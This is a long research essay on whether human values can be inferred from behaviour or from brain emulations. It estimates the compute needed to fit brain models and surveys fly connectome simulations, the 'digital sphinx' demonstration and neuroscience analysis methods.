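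*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that values are easier to infer than they look because people hold many of them for the sake of other values. Suppose Maria believes that eating less sugar would cut her risk of diabetes from 20% to 15%, and avoiding diabetes is worth 100 units to her (the numbers are invented). Eating less sugar is then worth 5 units to her, and an AI that knew this could predict what she would think of a new drug with the same effect. Such inferences would help a great deal in predicting her values in situations that have never arisen. But the method assumes that her values fit together rationally, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve wishes that depend on false beliefs.

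Language models may have learned many of the necessary assumptions from their training text, and could make a sensible guess about whether Maria would call the chocolate a mistake. This suggests that nobody has to write down every assumption by hand, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because treating what people say about their mistakes as generally true is itself a normative assumption. Where people disagree, as they might about the last two rows of the table, the models will have learned both sides.

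### How accurate the assumptions need to be

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how much damage small inaccuracies do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how many grams of chocolate Maria eats. For any data and any assumed model of her, there is a possible Maria who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true goal is so far from the one the method infers that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two goals. Hong and colleagues constructed this Maria by changing her probabilities only at the exact amounts in the data. If she had eaten 12.3 grams one day, her chance of eating 12.3 grams would change, but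 her chance of eating 12.4 would not. Real people are unlikely to have biases like this.

The encouraging result requires behaviour to depend on goals in a well-behaved way. Roughly, as one of her goals gets stronger, an action that has become less likely must never become more likely again. The inferred goal then satisfies

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of behaviour.

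The constant c measures how sharply the data distinguish between goals. The model's error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If Maria takes a chocolate 80% of the time and the model says 70%, the divergence is about 0.026. With c = 1, the average squared error in the inferred goal is at most 0.05, and halving the model's error halves this limit. With c = 0.01, the limit is 5, which could be too loose to be useful.

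Hong and colleagues found the same encouraging pattern in simulated grid worlds and a Lunar Lander game, including with data from human players. They also found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. They warn that in some environments a small error in the goal can cause a large difference in results, which is a concern for an AI with the power to change its surroundings.

These results do not solve the problem posed by the theorem, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one goal. Applying the limit to Maria also requires knowing the model's error, which nobody can measure from her behaviour without already knowing what she wants. The error is the difference between her behaviour and what the model predicts *given her true goal*. The anti-rational model fits her choices perfectly if it can also reverse her goal, but given her true goal it would predict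 the opposite of what she does. The result is a good reason to improve models that are roughly right, but it can't show whether a particular model is.

Other ways of finding the right model also have problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a list of known biases may leave out important ones, and that learning biases and preferences together still requires some limit on what the biases could be. Mindermann and Armstrong considered treating apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time in the conditions humans evolved in. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and it also assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they do not.

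### What brain data could rule out

The theorem is about behaviour, but a brain scan could also show how Maria produces hers. *Learning human preferences* calls a complete map from an agent's inputs to its outputs "black-box" knowledge, and knowledge of the agent's internal workings "white-box" knowledge. White-box knowledge can reveal things that behaviour never would, such as a desire that another process in Maria's brain always blocks. Even Christiano's unlimited table would contain no trace of that desire, but a recording of her brain might.

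Brain data could probably rule out some of the five explanations of her snacking. If she followed a fixed rule and wanted nothing, her brain would not need to represent how much each option was worth. In their food experiment, Cross and colleagues found brain activity that tracks how much each option is worth, which counts against the fixed-rule explanation.

Recordings might also show whether tiredness changes how strongly chocolate attracts her. Suppose the sight of chocolate produced an equally strong pull whether she was tired or rested, but a second process suppressed that pull only when she was rested. That would count against the rational explanation, in which her desire itself comes and goes. It would not help decide between the weak-willed and inhibited explanations, because in both the pull is constant and the suppressing process weakens when she is tired. They differ only over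 whether the pull or the suppressing process represents what she really wants.

The anti-rational explanation is hard to rule out by measurement. A circuit that seeks high values of a signal also avoids low values of it, so a researcher could label the signal "reward", or put a minus sign in front and label it "cost", and the wiring would be identical. Researchers call it reward because animals repeat actions that raise it. This assumes that animals generally seek what they want, which is very reasonable but doesn't come from the recordings.

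There may also be several valid accounts of what a mechanism computes, even when the mechanism is completely known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained artificial neural networks on simple logical tasks and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Often, several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether they matched the network's internal causes and effects.

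This is only indirect evidence about brains, which are vastly larger and do much more varied tasks. Fewer explanations might fit a richer task, and those that remained might agree about a person's values. But the researchers could see every connection in their networks and change any of them, while neuroscientists can't yet determine even the parameters of a brain model with confidence.

### A complete brain model still needs a rule

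*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, from June Ku's metaethical.ai project, assumes unlimited compute and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Even with these, it has to specify how to calculate what an AI should do, which it does in program code.

The program first searches for a decision algorithm that describes each brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of neurons firing. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure, compress its behaviour as much as possible, and describe the person as coherent and rational where possible. Next, the program assigns content to the beliefs, starting from sense data and building up through logical and causal combinations. To find the person's rational values, it averages the values they would end up with across many ways they might develop. It gives more weight to the ways that better satisfy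 the person's own standards for making decisions without distorting their values for unrelated reasons.

None of these rules comes from the brain model. Charity is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong said was necessary, and it works well for excluding the anti-rational Maria. But by itself it would favour the fully rational explanation, in which she never makes a mistake. The requirement to match her brain might exclude that explanation. The choice between the weak-willed and inhibited explanations would then depend on which of her decision-making standards the program identified. A different philosopher could write different rules and get different values from the same brain.

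One commenter doubted that anyone knew how to compute the program's key steps. Ku replied that only finding the shortest possible description was uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it, though the rest might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. The program examines how each brain would respond to all possible inputs. If a person received 1,000 bits of input in one second (a very low figure, chosen for illustration), there would be about 10^301 possible inputs. Testing each one on an emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 10^319 FLOP.

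Ku did not expect a real AI to do this. *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* proposes that a scaled-down version would use heuristics and ordinary data about people, but would still need an accurate concept of what it was approximating. As with Christiano's U, estimating the answer might take far less compute than calculating it.

### What a compute figure would have to specify

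To give a meaningful compute figure for extraction, researchers first have to decide what they mean by "values", what counts as a belief, and which actions count as mistakes. They also have to decide how accurate the answer must be, and whether the AI needs exactly one goal or can work with a set of possible goals.

The figure can change enormously with these choices. If a researcher describes Maria's circumstances with 10 variables, each with 10 possible values, there are 10^10 possible situations. One pass of a standard method for calculating her best choices takes roughly (number of actions) × (number of situations)² operations, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP if she has two options. If emulating her brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, the same compute could emulate it for about three minutes. With 20 variables, one pass takes 2 × 10^40 FLOP, enough to emulate her brain for 600 trillion years. Inferring her goals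 usually requires many passes for each goal tested. Approximation with neural networks can avoid much of this computation, but how much accuracy the researcher can give up depends on what the answer is for.

Some of these decisions can wait. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Similarly, if Maria opposes torture on every reasonable account of her values, an AI can avoid torturing people without settling whether she is weak-willed or inhibited about chocolate. Where the reasonable accounts differ, someone has to choose a rule, unless the scheme lets an emulated Maria think it over and decide for herself.

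## The cost of fitting a brain model to recorded data

Before an emulated Maria could think anything over, someone would have to find the parameters that make a brain model behave like her brain. This fitting is the main reason to expect extraction to take more compute than emulation. How much more depends on how many times the fitting procedure runs the model and how much compute each run takes.

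### A formula for fitting compute

Most modern fitting methods work in passes. In each pass, the computer runs the model forwards through the recordings and measures how far its output is from the data. It then works backwards through the calculation to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. In deep learning, the backward half takes about twice as much compute as the forward half, so a full pass takes about three times as much as running the model.

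The following formula is a rough derivation from these facts, not a published result. If the recordings last S seconds, the model takes c FLOP per simulated second, and the procedure makes K passes, then

fitting compute ≈ 3 × K × S × c.

Running an emulation that needs C FLOP/s for T seconds of simulated time takes C × T FLOP. If the model being fitted is the emulation itself, fitting it to T seconds of recorded data always takes more compute than running it for T seconds. One pass through the data takes 3 times as much, and 1,000 passes take 3,000 times as much. In this case, people who expect extraction to take more compute than emulation are right.

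But the recordings and the emulation can cover different lengths of time. With 1,000 passes over one hour of recordings, fitting an emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s takes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as running it for 125 days. Emulating a thousand years of reflection would take almost 3,000 times as much compute as the fitting.

A surrogate takes less compute to fit than the emulation takes to run if 3KSc is less than CT, which means

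c / C < T / (3KS).

For example, if K = 1,000, S = T and C = 10^18 FLOP/s, the surrogate must use less than about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The table shows how both results change with the number of passes.

| Passes (K) | Fitting the emulation to one hour of data takes as much compute as running it for | Limit on the surrogate's running cost when S = T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| 10 | 30 hours | 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
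| 1,000 | 125 days | 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| 100,000 | 34 years | 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| 10 million | 3,400 years | 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s |

Existing surrogates are well below most of these limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters, like those trained on human choices, needs about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s to read five tokens a second. A billion-parameter model of brain activity needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to process 1,000 tokens a second. Fitting either model with 100,000 passes over the data would still take less compute than running the emulation.

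For detailed brain models, the factor of 3 is a minimum. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) describes software for fitting models of neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, and reports that calculating one adjustment took 3 to 20 times as much compute as running the model. With a factor of 20 instead of 3, the 125 days in the table become 2.3 years.

Part of the reason is memory, because working backwards requires the state of the model at every time step. The synapses of a human brain emulation would take up about 2.7 petabytes, so saving them at each of the 10,000 steps in one simulated second would take about 27,000 petabytes. Jaxley saves only some of the steps and recalculates the others as needed, which takes less memory but more compute. Even so, fitting an emulation would require a larger machine than running it.

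### How many passes fitting takes

K depends greatly on the fitting method. The crudest method is to try every possible parameter setting, which doubles the number of runs for each extra bit needed to specify the parameters. 10^30 FLOP, equal to ten thousand training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, would be enough to run the emulation through an hour of data about 280 million times. That would cover 28 bits, enough to try every combination of 128 values for each of four parameters. A detailed model of a single neuron can have more than a thousand parameters. Carrying out Christiano's 2012 definition literally would require this kind of search.

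Gradient fitting avoids the search by using the gradient, which is how much the error would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. The computer can use it to change all the parameters at once in a direction that reduces the error. One way to find the gradient is to nudge each parameter in turn and rerun the model, which takes one run per parameter. Backpropagation, the method of working backwards described above, finds the whole gradient in one sweep, so the compute hardly depends on the number of parameters.

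Deistler and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 detailed neurons with a million synapses and 3.2 million parameters. Simulating a fifth of a second took 21 seconds on one A100 chip, and computing the gradient by backpropagation took 144 seconds. Estimating the gradient for a single update by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

They also compared gradient fitting with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate parameter settings and produce new ones by varying and combining the best. On a neuron with 19 parameters, gradient fitting needed about a tenth as many simulations. On a neuron with 1,390 parameters, it found a close match within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500 steps.

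The number of passes in these experiments varied widely. To match recordings from real neurons, Deistler and colleagues started from 1,000 different settings and took 50 steps from each, or 50,000 passes over a fifth of a second of data. A model of a cell in the mouse retina needed ten passes over about 15,000 pairs of images and recordings. A network of 858 neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits in seven passes. Assuming the standard set of 60,000 training images, those passes would have taken about a week on one chip at 25 seconds per step.

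The number of passes over the data, K, was small when data were plentiful, because the computer could adjust the parameters thousands of times in a single pass. So 1,000 passes over an hour of recordings is a plausible guess for an emulation, though it extrapolates from models with about 100,000 parameters to one with more than 100 trillion.

If the guess is roughly right, the objection raised in 2012 looks weak as a claim about compute. A year with a hundred times the computing power of a standard emulation allows about 290,000 passes over an hour of data, or 44,000 with the less favourable factor of 20. However, gradient fitting needs a starting model with roughly the right structure. If the wiring is unknown, fitting may stop at a mediocre solution that small adjustments can't improve.

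Longer recordings are also harder to fit. Deistler and colleagues could fit data up to one second long but struggled to go much further. Small changes can grow rapidly in a network of neurons, which makes the gradient over a long run unreliable. Researchers could divide an hour of recordings into one-second pieces and fit those, but each piece would contain almost no information about processes that take minutes or days. Those include the learning rules an emulated Maria would need to change her mind.

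Even good methods can produce a poor fit. When Deistler and colleagues tested the retina model on new images, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.25 with the recordings, and 0.51 at the best of 147 recording sites. The model covered only a single cell, and its data were far better than anyone has for a living person's brain.

### Learning to work backwards from simulations

Simulation-based inference does not need the model's gradient. Researchers run the model with many randomly drawn parameter settings, then train a neural network to estimate the parameters from the simulated recordings. When given the real recordings, the network produces a range of plausible values for each parameter, which also shows how precisely the data determine it. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to models of neural activity in *Training deep neural density estimators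 to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*.

*Methods and considerations for estimating parameters in biophysically detailed neural models* reports the compute for several small examples. Each used 100,000 simulations, which generally took under eight hours on 256 processor cores. Training the neural network took less than 20 minutes on 32 cores, so the simulations used nearly all the compute.

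*Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit* applies the method to whole-brain network models, which usually represent entire regions instead of individual neurons. The standard alternative is to calculate how probable the recordings are under each setting of the model's parameters. This requires adding up the probabilities of every hidden course of brain activity that could have produced the recordings, which can take too much compute to be practical.

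For a human brain emulation, 100,000 one-hour simulations would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as running the emulation for 11 years. An AI company could afford that, but 100,000 random settings are far too few for a model with many parameters. Trying every combination of ten values for five parameters takes 100,000 runs, and for 19 parameters it takes 10^19. Deistler and colleagues say that the method does not scale to models with many parameters.

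If someone found a way to scale this method, it could need little compute per person. Once researchers have trained the neural network, they can apply it to another person's recordings without rerunning the simulations, as long as the same brain model suits both people.

### Fitting neurons separately

An emulation project might never fit a model of the whole brain at once. Mineault and colleagues distinguish top-down models, which are fitted to behaviour and recordings, from bottom-up models, which are built mainly from the brain's structure. A bottom-up project would take the wiring from a scan, sort the neurons into types, and fit a model of each type to laboratory recordings.

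Fitting a model of each neuron type would take little compute compared with running the emulation. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 types and each fit takes 50,000 passes over a fifth of a second of data, as in Deistler and colleagues' experiment. With the five-compartment neurons described earlier and a factor of 20, fitting one type takes about 7 × 10^11 FLOP. Fitting all 10,000 takes 7 × 10^15 FLOP, enough to run the emulation for less than a hundredth of a second at 10^18 FLOP/s. Using neurons with 10,000 compartments raises the total to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 14 seconds of emulation.

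Fitting all 86 billion five-compartment neurons individually would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as running the emulation for 17 hours. Researchers fit single neurons on modest hardware. *Identifying multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models with high-density extracellular voltage recordings* (2025) used a laptop for most of its experiments and one H100 chip for the largest neurons.

Fitting a brain model could take thousands of times as much compute as running it if researchers have only coarse recordings of a whole brain, or a tiny fraction as much if they have the wiring and good recordings of individual cells. The two camps in the 2012 discussion could therefore have reached opposite conclusions without either making a mistake about computers.

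The separate approach needs a scan to supply everything that recordings of single cells leave out, including the strength of each synapse. It also assumes that a neuron in Maria's brain behaves like neurons of the same type in a laboratory dish. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers very rarely have data on both the structure and the activity of the same brain, and that inferring function from structure alone is still unsolved.

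The most encouraging result comes from the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled 64 types of cell, covering tens of thousands of neurons. They took the wiring from a connectome and gave all cells of a type the same parameters. They set those parameters by training the network on a visual task instead of fitting it to recordings. The trained network predicted how real neurons in the fly's motion-detecting system respond. This suggests that knowing a circuit's wiring and purpose can replace a lot of recording, but the purpose of a human frontal lobe is much harder to specify.

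### Different parameters can fit the same recordings

A brain model can fit the recorded data perfectly and still be wrong. Haspel, Baker and colleagues argue in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that it is "essentially impossible" to work out from behaviour, or even from neurons' ongoing activity, how neurons affect one another, because many different neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour.

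Deistler and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity inside one simulated neuron. They fitted 1,390 parameters to the voltage in every branch of the cell, which is much more than most experiments record, and found many parameter settings that matched. These settings had similar values for some ion channels in some parts of the cell and widely different values for others. With more compute, they would have found more matching settings but still not known which was correct.

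In a network, unrecorded neurons make this worse. Suppose neurons X and Y both receive input from an unrecorded neuron, Z, and X has no effect on Y. The activity of X and Y will rise and fall together, so a standard fit will wrongly include an effect of X on Y. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) simulates this situation and finds that the error remains however much data is added.

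Their solution is to make X fire at random times with a laser, using neurons that researchers have genetically altered to respond to light. Because the laser's timing has nothing to do with Z, any response in Y that follows the laser must have come through X. In the simplest case,

effect of X on Y = (change in Y caused by the laser) / (change in X caused by the laser).

Suppose the laser adds 10 spikes per second to X and 2 to Y. X's effect on Y is then 0.2. If Y's firing doesn't change, the effect is zero, even if the two neurons normally fire together.

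A fly's brain has around 10^10 pairs of neurons to test in this way, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse, so a connectome shows which effects are probably zero. Pospisil and colleagues tested the value of this information in a simulation of 121,327 neurons, stimulating one neuron and recording all the others. Starting from the connectome reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. With the longest recordings, estimates made with the connectome explained most of the variation in the true effects, while estimates made without it explained none. With enough data, the method can also correct mistakes in the connectome.

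Haspel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simulated network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, and disturbing the neurons during recording improved them greatly. For the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, they estimate that researchers would need about 900,000 seconds of recordings of the entire nervous system. That is 250 hours, though the paper mistakenly gives this as 250 days. A laboratory could spread the recordings over 900 worms, because every worm has the same 302 neurons and researchers can identify each one.

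If 250 hours of recordings were enough for a human brain, 1,000 passes over them would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as running the emulation for 86 years. But it would almost certainly take more than 250 hours, because a human brain has about 7 × 10^21 pairs of neurons. Haspel and colleagues say that it seems infeasible to stimulate and measure human cortical neurons, which have 10,000 inputs each. They hope instead to learn from worms how to predict a neuron's behaviour from a connectome that also shows the neuron's molecules.

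Pooling data from many people would not solve the problem for Maria, because the connections that hold her memories and commitments are unique to her. Nobody can put light-sensitive proteins into all of her neurons while she is alive, so researchers would have to rely mostly on passive scans. If a scanner read a million blocks of tissue once a second, at 8 bits per reading, the 140 hours that the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to record per person would produce about 4 × 10^12 bits. Storing one bit for each of 170 trillion synapses would take more than 40 times as many bits.

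The scans would contain 400 times as many bits as necessary by Christiano's much lower estimate of 10^10 bits for a brain. But most bits in a brain scan are noise or repeat information in neighbouring blocks.

### How much of a virtual fly comes from measurement

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much a connectome can replace fitting. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of about 140,000 fly neurons and 50 million connections. They used the simplest kind of point neuron and hardly fitted anything. Every neuron had the same parameters, and the strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Shiu and colleagues found the constant by trial and error.

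The model reproduced parts of the feeding and grooming circuits with a single fitted number, which is strong evidence that wiring alone determines some behaviour. But wiring varies little between flies, and Mineault notes that learning shapes the mammalian cortex much more than the fly brain, so the same approach may achieve much less with Maria's brain.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected this brain model to a virtual body. Its video shows a fly following taste cues towards slices of banana, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and eating. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious and describes where each part of the system came from.

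| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | Measured with electron microscopes |
| Whether each synapse excites or inhibits | Predicted from the microscope images |
| Properties of the neurons | The same assumed values for every neuron |
| Strength of the connections | Synapse counts times one fitted constant |
| Shape of the body | Measured with an X-ray scan |
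| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Chosen by hand |

Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals from the body and sends commands back. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. Eon Systems used only a few of them, including two for steering and one for walking speed. The brain model can send a command to turn left, but trained controllers control how the six legs move. The simulated fly also has a visual system, which Eon Systems calls somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on the fly's behavior.

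The virtual fly largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. A real fly responds differently to sugar when it is hungry than when it has just eaten, but the virtual fly has no hunger state to change its response. So the demonstration reproduces a feeding reflex but leaves out most of what determines how much a fly wants food. Eon Systems says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

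Newer connectomes could remove some of the hand-made links. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the first adult fly connectome to include the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The male fly connectome from the Janelia research campus also covers both, so a model can follow signals from the brain to the neurons that control muscles. Running such a model takes little hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one programmable chip.

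After the release of the male connectome, people posted videos of fly brains playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber, trading cryptocurrency and controlling a robot. Mineault looked for their source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player, for example, was trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Other projects added a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome's own parameters by backpropagation, which he thinks makes the connectome "beside the point".

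Research models also differ in how much training they use. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller with the fly's wiring to move a virtual body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses no training. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes still work when engineered parts move the body, but coordination needs stand-ins. Untrained wiring therefore seems enough for some reflexes, but researchers still have to supply much of the rest.

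### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon Systems' announcement, another team attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and got it to walk. This showed that realistic behavior proves little about whether a brain model is accurate. The team called the result a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

The worm model had 302 neurons, wired according to the worm's connectome. The team randomly assigned signals from the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, regardless of whether they carried touch or position. They left the worm's connections unchanged. Then they trained a separate neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, rewarding it for imitating recordings of real flies.

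The sphinx walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. The trained network had done all the learning. The worm's brain only supplied activity varied enough for the network to use, and the team expected that a randomly wired network in its place would have worked just as well.

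This shows that lifelike walking is no evidence for a brain model when trained controllers produce the walking. Eon Systems' fly still has some meaning, because its brain model comes from the right animal and the team chose neurons with known roles in steering and feeding.

A human emulation could mislead people in the same way. Suppose engineers fitted a rough model of Maria's brain and trained a language model to turn its activity into speech, using her emails as examples. The system might talk exactly like Maria and defend her views on sugar even if the brain model were badly wrong or based on someone else's brain, because the language model could have learned her style and views from the emails.

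One check is to swap in a different brain model, retrain the translator, and see whether performance gets worse. A stronger check is to disturb the model and the real brain in the same way and compare their responses. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of brain emulations to include responses to controlled disturbances as well as behaviour. Researchers would have to collect the comparison data from Maria before scanning her brain to make the connectome, because the scan destroys the brain.

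## Whether a working emulation makes values cheap to read

Suppose researchers solve the scanning and fitting problems and run an emulation that matches Maria's recorded behaviour in every test. They still don't have an account of her values. They could ask the emulated Maria for one, giving her as long as she needs to think, or they could try to read her values from the emulation's neurons.

Asking the emulated person about her values takes little extra compute if she can answer quickly, but a lot if she has to reflect for centuries. Reading her values directly from the emulated neurons might avoid that long reflection, but studies of much simpler systems suggest that complete access to a mechanism is not enough to understand it.

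### Asking the emulated person

At 10^18 FLOP/s, 10,000 questions of one minute each take

10,000 × 60 × 10^18 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a week of brain time, which takes 2% of the compute needed to emulate Maria for a year and 0.6% of the compute used in a 10^26 FLOP training run. That is little extra compute for anyone who already has the emulation.

Interviewing an emulation is still expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the hardware for one emulation costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so each one-minute question costs roughly $330 to $1,300. Park and colleagues paid $60 for a whole interview and a round of surveys, so it would make little sense to ask an emulation anything that the living Maria could have answered.

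A living person gets tired, remembers the last question and tries to be consistent. Researchers could avoid these problems with the emulated Maria by saving her state and returning to it before each question, so that no answer affects the next. They could ask every question a hundred times in different wordings, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and see which answers stay the same. They could also put her in front of a bowl of chocolates when she is tired or rested and watch what she does, instead of asking what she would do.

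This would measure stable dispositions very well, but it would not show which of her choices were mistakes, since even a complete record of behaviour is consistent with many different goals.

### Letting her think for longer

Some value-specification schemes need to know what Maria would conclude after long reflection, which takes far more brain time.

| What the emulated Maria does | Brain time | FLOP at 10^18 FLOP/s |
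|---|---|---|
| Answers 10,000 questions in a minute each | 1 week | 6 × 10^23 |
| Spends an eight-hour day on each of 10,000 questions | 9 years | 3 × 10^26 |
| Reflects for a thousand years | 1,000 years | 3 × 10^28 |
| Reflects for a thousand years with 99 emulated colleagues | 100,000 years in total | 3 × 10^30 |

A thousand years of reflection takes about 50,000 times as much compute as the short interview. It also requires the emulation's learning rules to be much more accurate, because they hardly affect a one-minute answer but determine almost everything she comes to believe over centuries.

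Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that small errors can add up even in the wiring. Software that reconstructs a brain from microscope images misses some synapses, and enough of these omissions could erase or distort memories. Errors in the learning rules could add up over the whole period of reflection.

Small daily errors change an opinion far more if they all push in the same direction. Suppose wrong rules shift Maria's opinion each day by 0.01% of the distance between two opposing views (an invented number). If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 1% after 30 years and 6% after a thousand. If they always go in the same direction, the total is 0.3% after a month and 110% after 30 years, enough to turn her view into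 its opposite.

Opinions don't really add up like this. The errors would fade if good arguments kept bringing Maria back to the same conclusion, but they would grow if a small difference in the first year started a new train of thought. Nobody knows which would happen more often.

It would also be hard to tell whether something had gone wrong. Linssen and Koene propose measuring an emulation's fidelity by testing how well its behaviour matches that of the original person or a typical brain. Recordings of Maria from before the scan could be used to check short-term behaviour, but they can't show how her views would have changed afterwards. Data on typical people might reveal a gross failure, such as a personality that changes more in ten years than anyone's normally does. But no human has reflected for a thousand years, so there is nothing to compare the emulation with beyond a normal lifetime.

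Researchers could run several copies of Maria and see whether they reach the same conclusion. That would show how sensitive the result is to small differences, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the learning rules, because all the copies would share it.

Even a perfect emulation might answer a moral question wrongly or not at all. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, one participant suggested that a person shut away for life to answer such a question might become resentful or mentally ill, and might give a wrong answer out of spite. They also thought someone with unlimited computing power would be tempted to enjoy it and put off the task indefinitely. Christiano had imagined the person creating a community, but another participant thought keeping it productive and stopping its values from drifting would be far too hard for one person.

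Christiano thought that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. It isn't obvious whether that would be an error or an insight.

### Full access to a microprocessor

Reading Maria's values from her neurons would avoid the centuries of reflection and the need to rely on what she says about herself. An emulation looks ideal for this because researchers could record every neuron, silence any of them and repeat each experiment exactly.

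Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much understanding this kind of access provides. They studied the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which let them simulate it perfectly and run old video games on the simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. They could check the results because engineers know exactly how the chip works.

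In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were needed for some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who didn't know that might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

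Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between areas of the chip found some real connections and missed others. Another method compressed all the transistors' activity into six patterns. Some of these matched real signals, the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but those signals don't explain how the chip processes information.

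The same thing could easily happen with Maria. If researchers silenced a group of neurons and she stopped taking chocolates, those neurons might be responsible for her love of sugar or for moving her arm.

This is a single case study, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains. They only simulated the games starting up, and they think removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. Researchers have since developed better methods. But the chip should have been much easier to understand than a brain, because it is tiny, has only one type of transistor and always responds to the same input in the same way. The study is good evidence that a wiring diagram, a perfect simulation and unlimited data are not enough without the right methods of analysis.

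### How hard it is to find the neurons responsible

Better methods may help, but for some questions no method can be fast in every case. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagines a researcher who knows an animal's complete wiring and can switch any neurons on or off while watching for one behaviour. One of these questions is which neurons form the smallest set that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. This limit also applies to an exact simulation that the researcher can manipulate at will, and so to emulations.

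The obvious approach is to test every possible set of neurons, but just 100 candidate neurons form about 10^30 sets. If each test requires emulating one second of brain activity at 10^18 FLOP/s, testing them all takes 10^48 FLOP. Ramaswamy proves that no method can find the right set quickly in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

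Ramaswamy describes the number of experiments as growing exponentially. But assuming that P and NP differ rules out only methods whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons. Proving exponential growth would require a stronger assumption.

A living person could not undergo even one experiment per neuron, because the brain has more neurons than a lifetime has seconds. Copying an emulation removes that limit, but testing each of its 86 billion neurons for one second would take 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP, as much compute as 860 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

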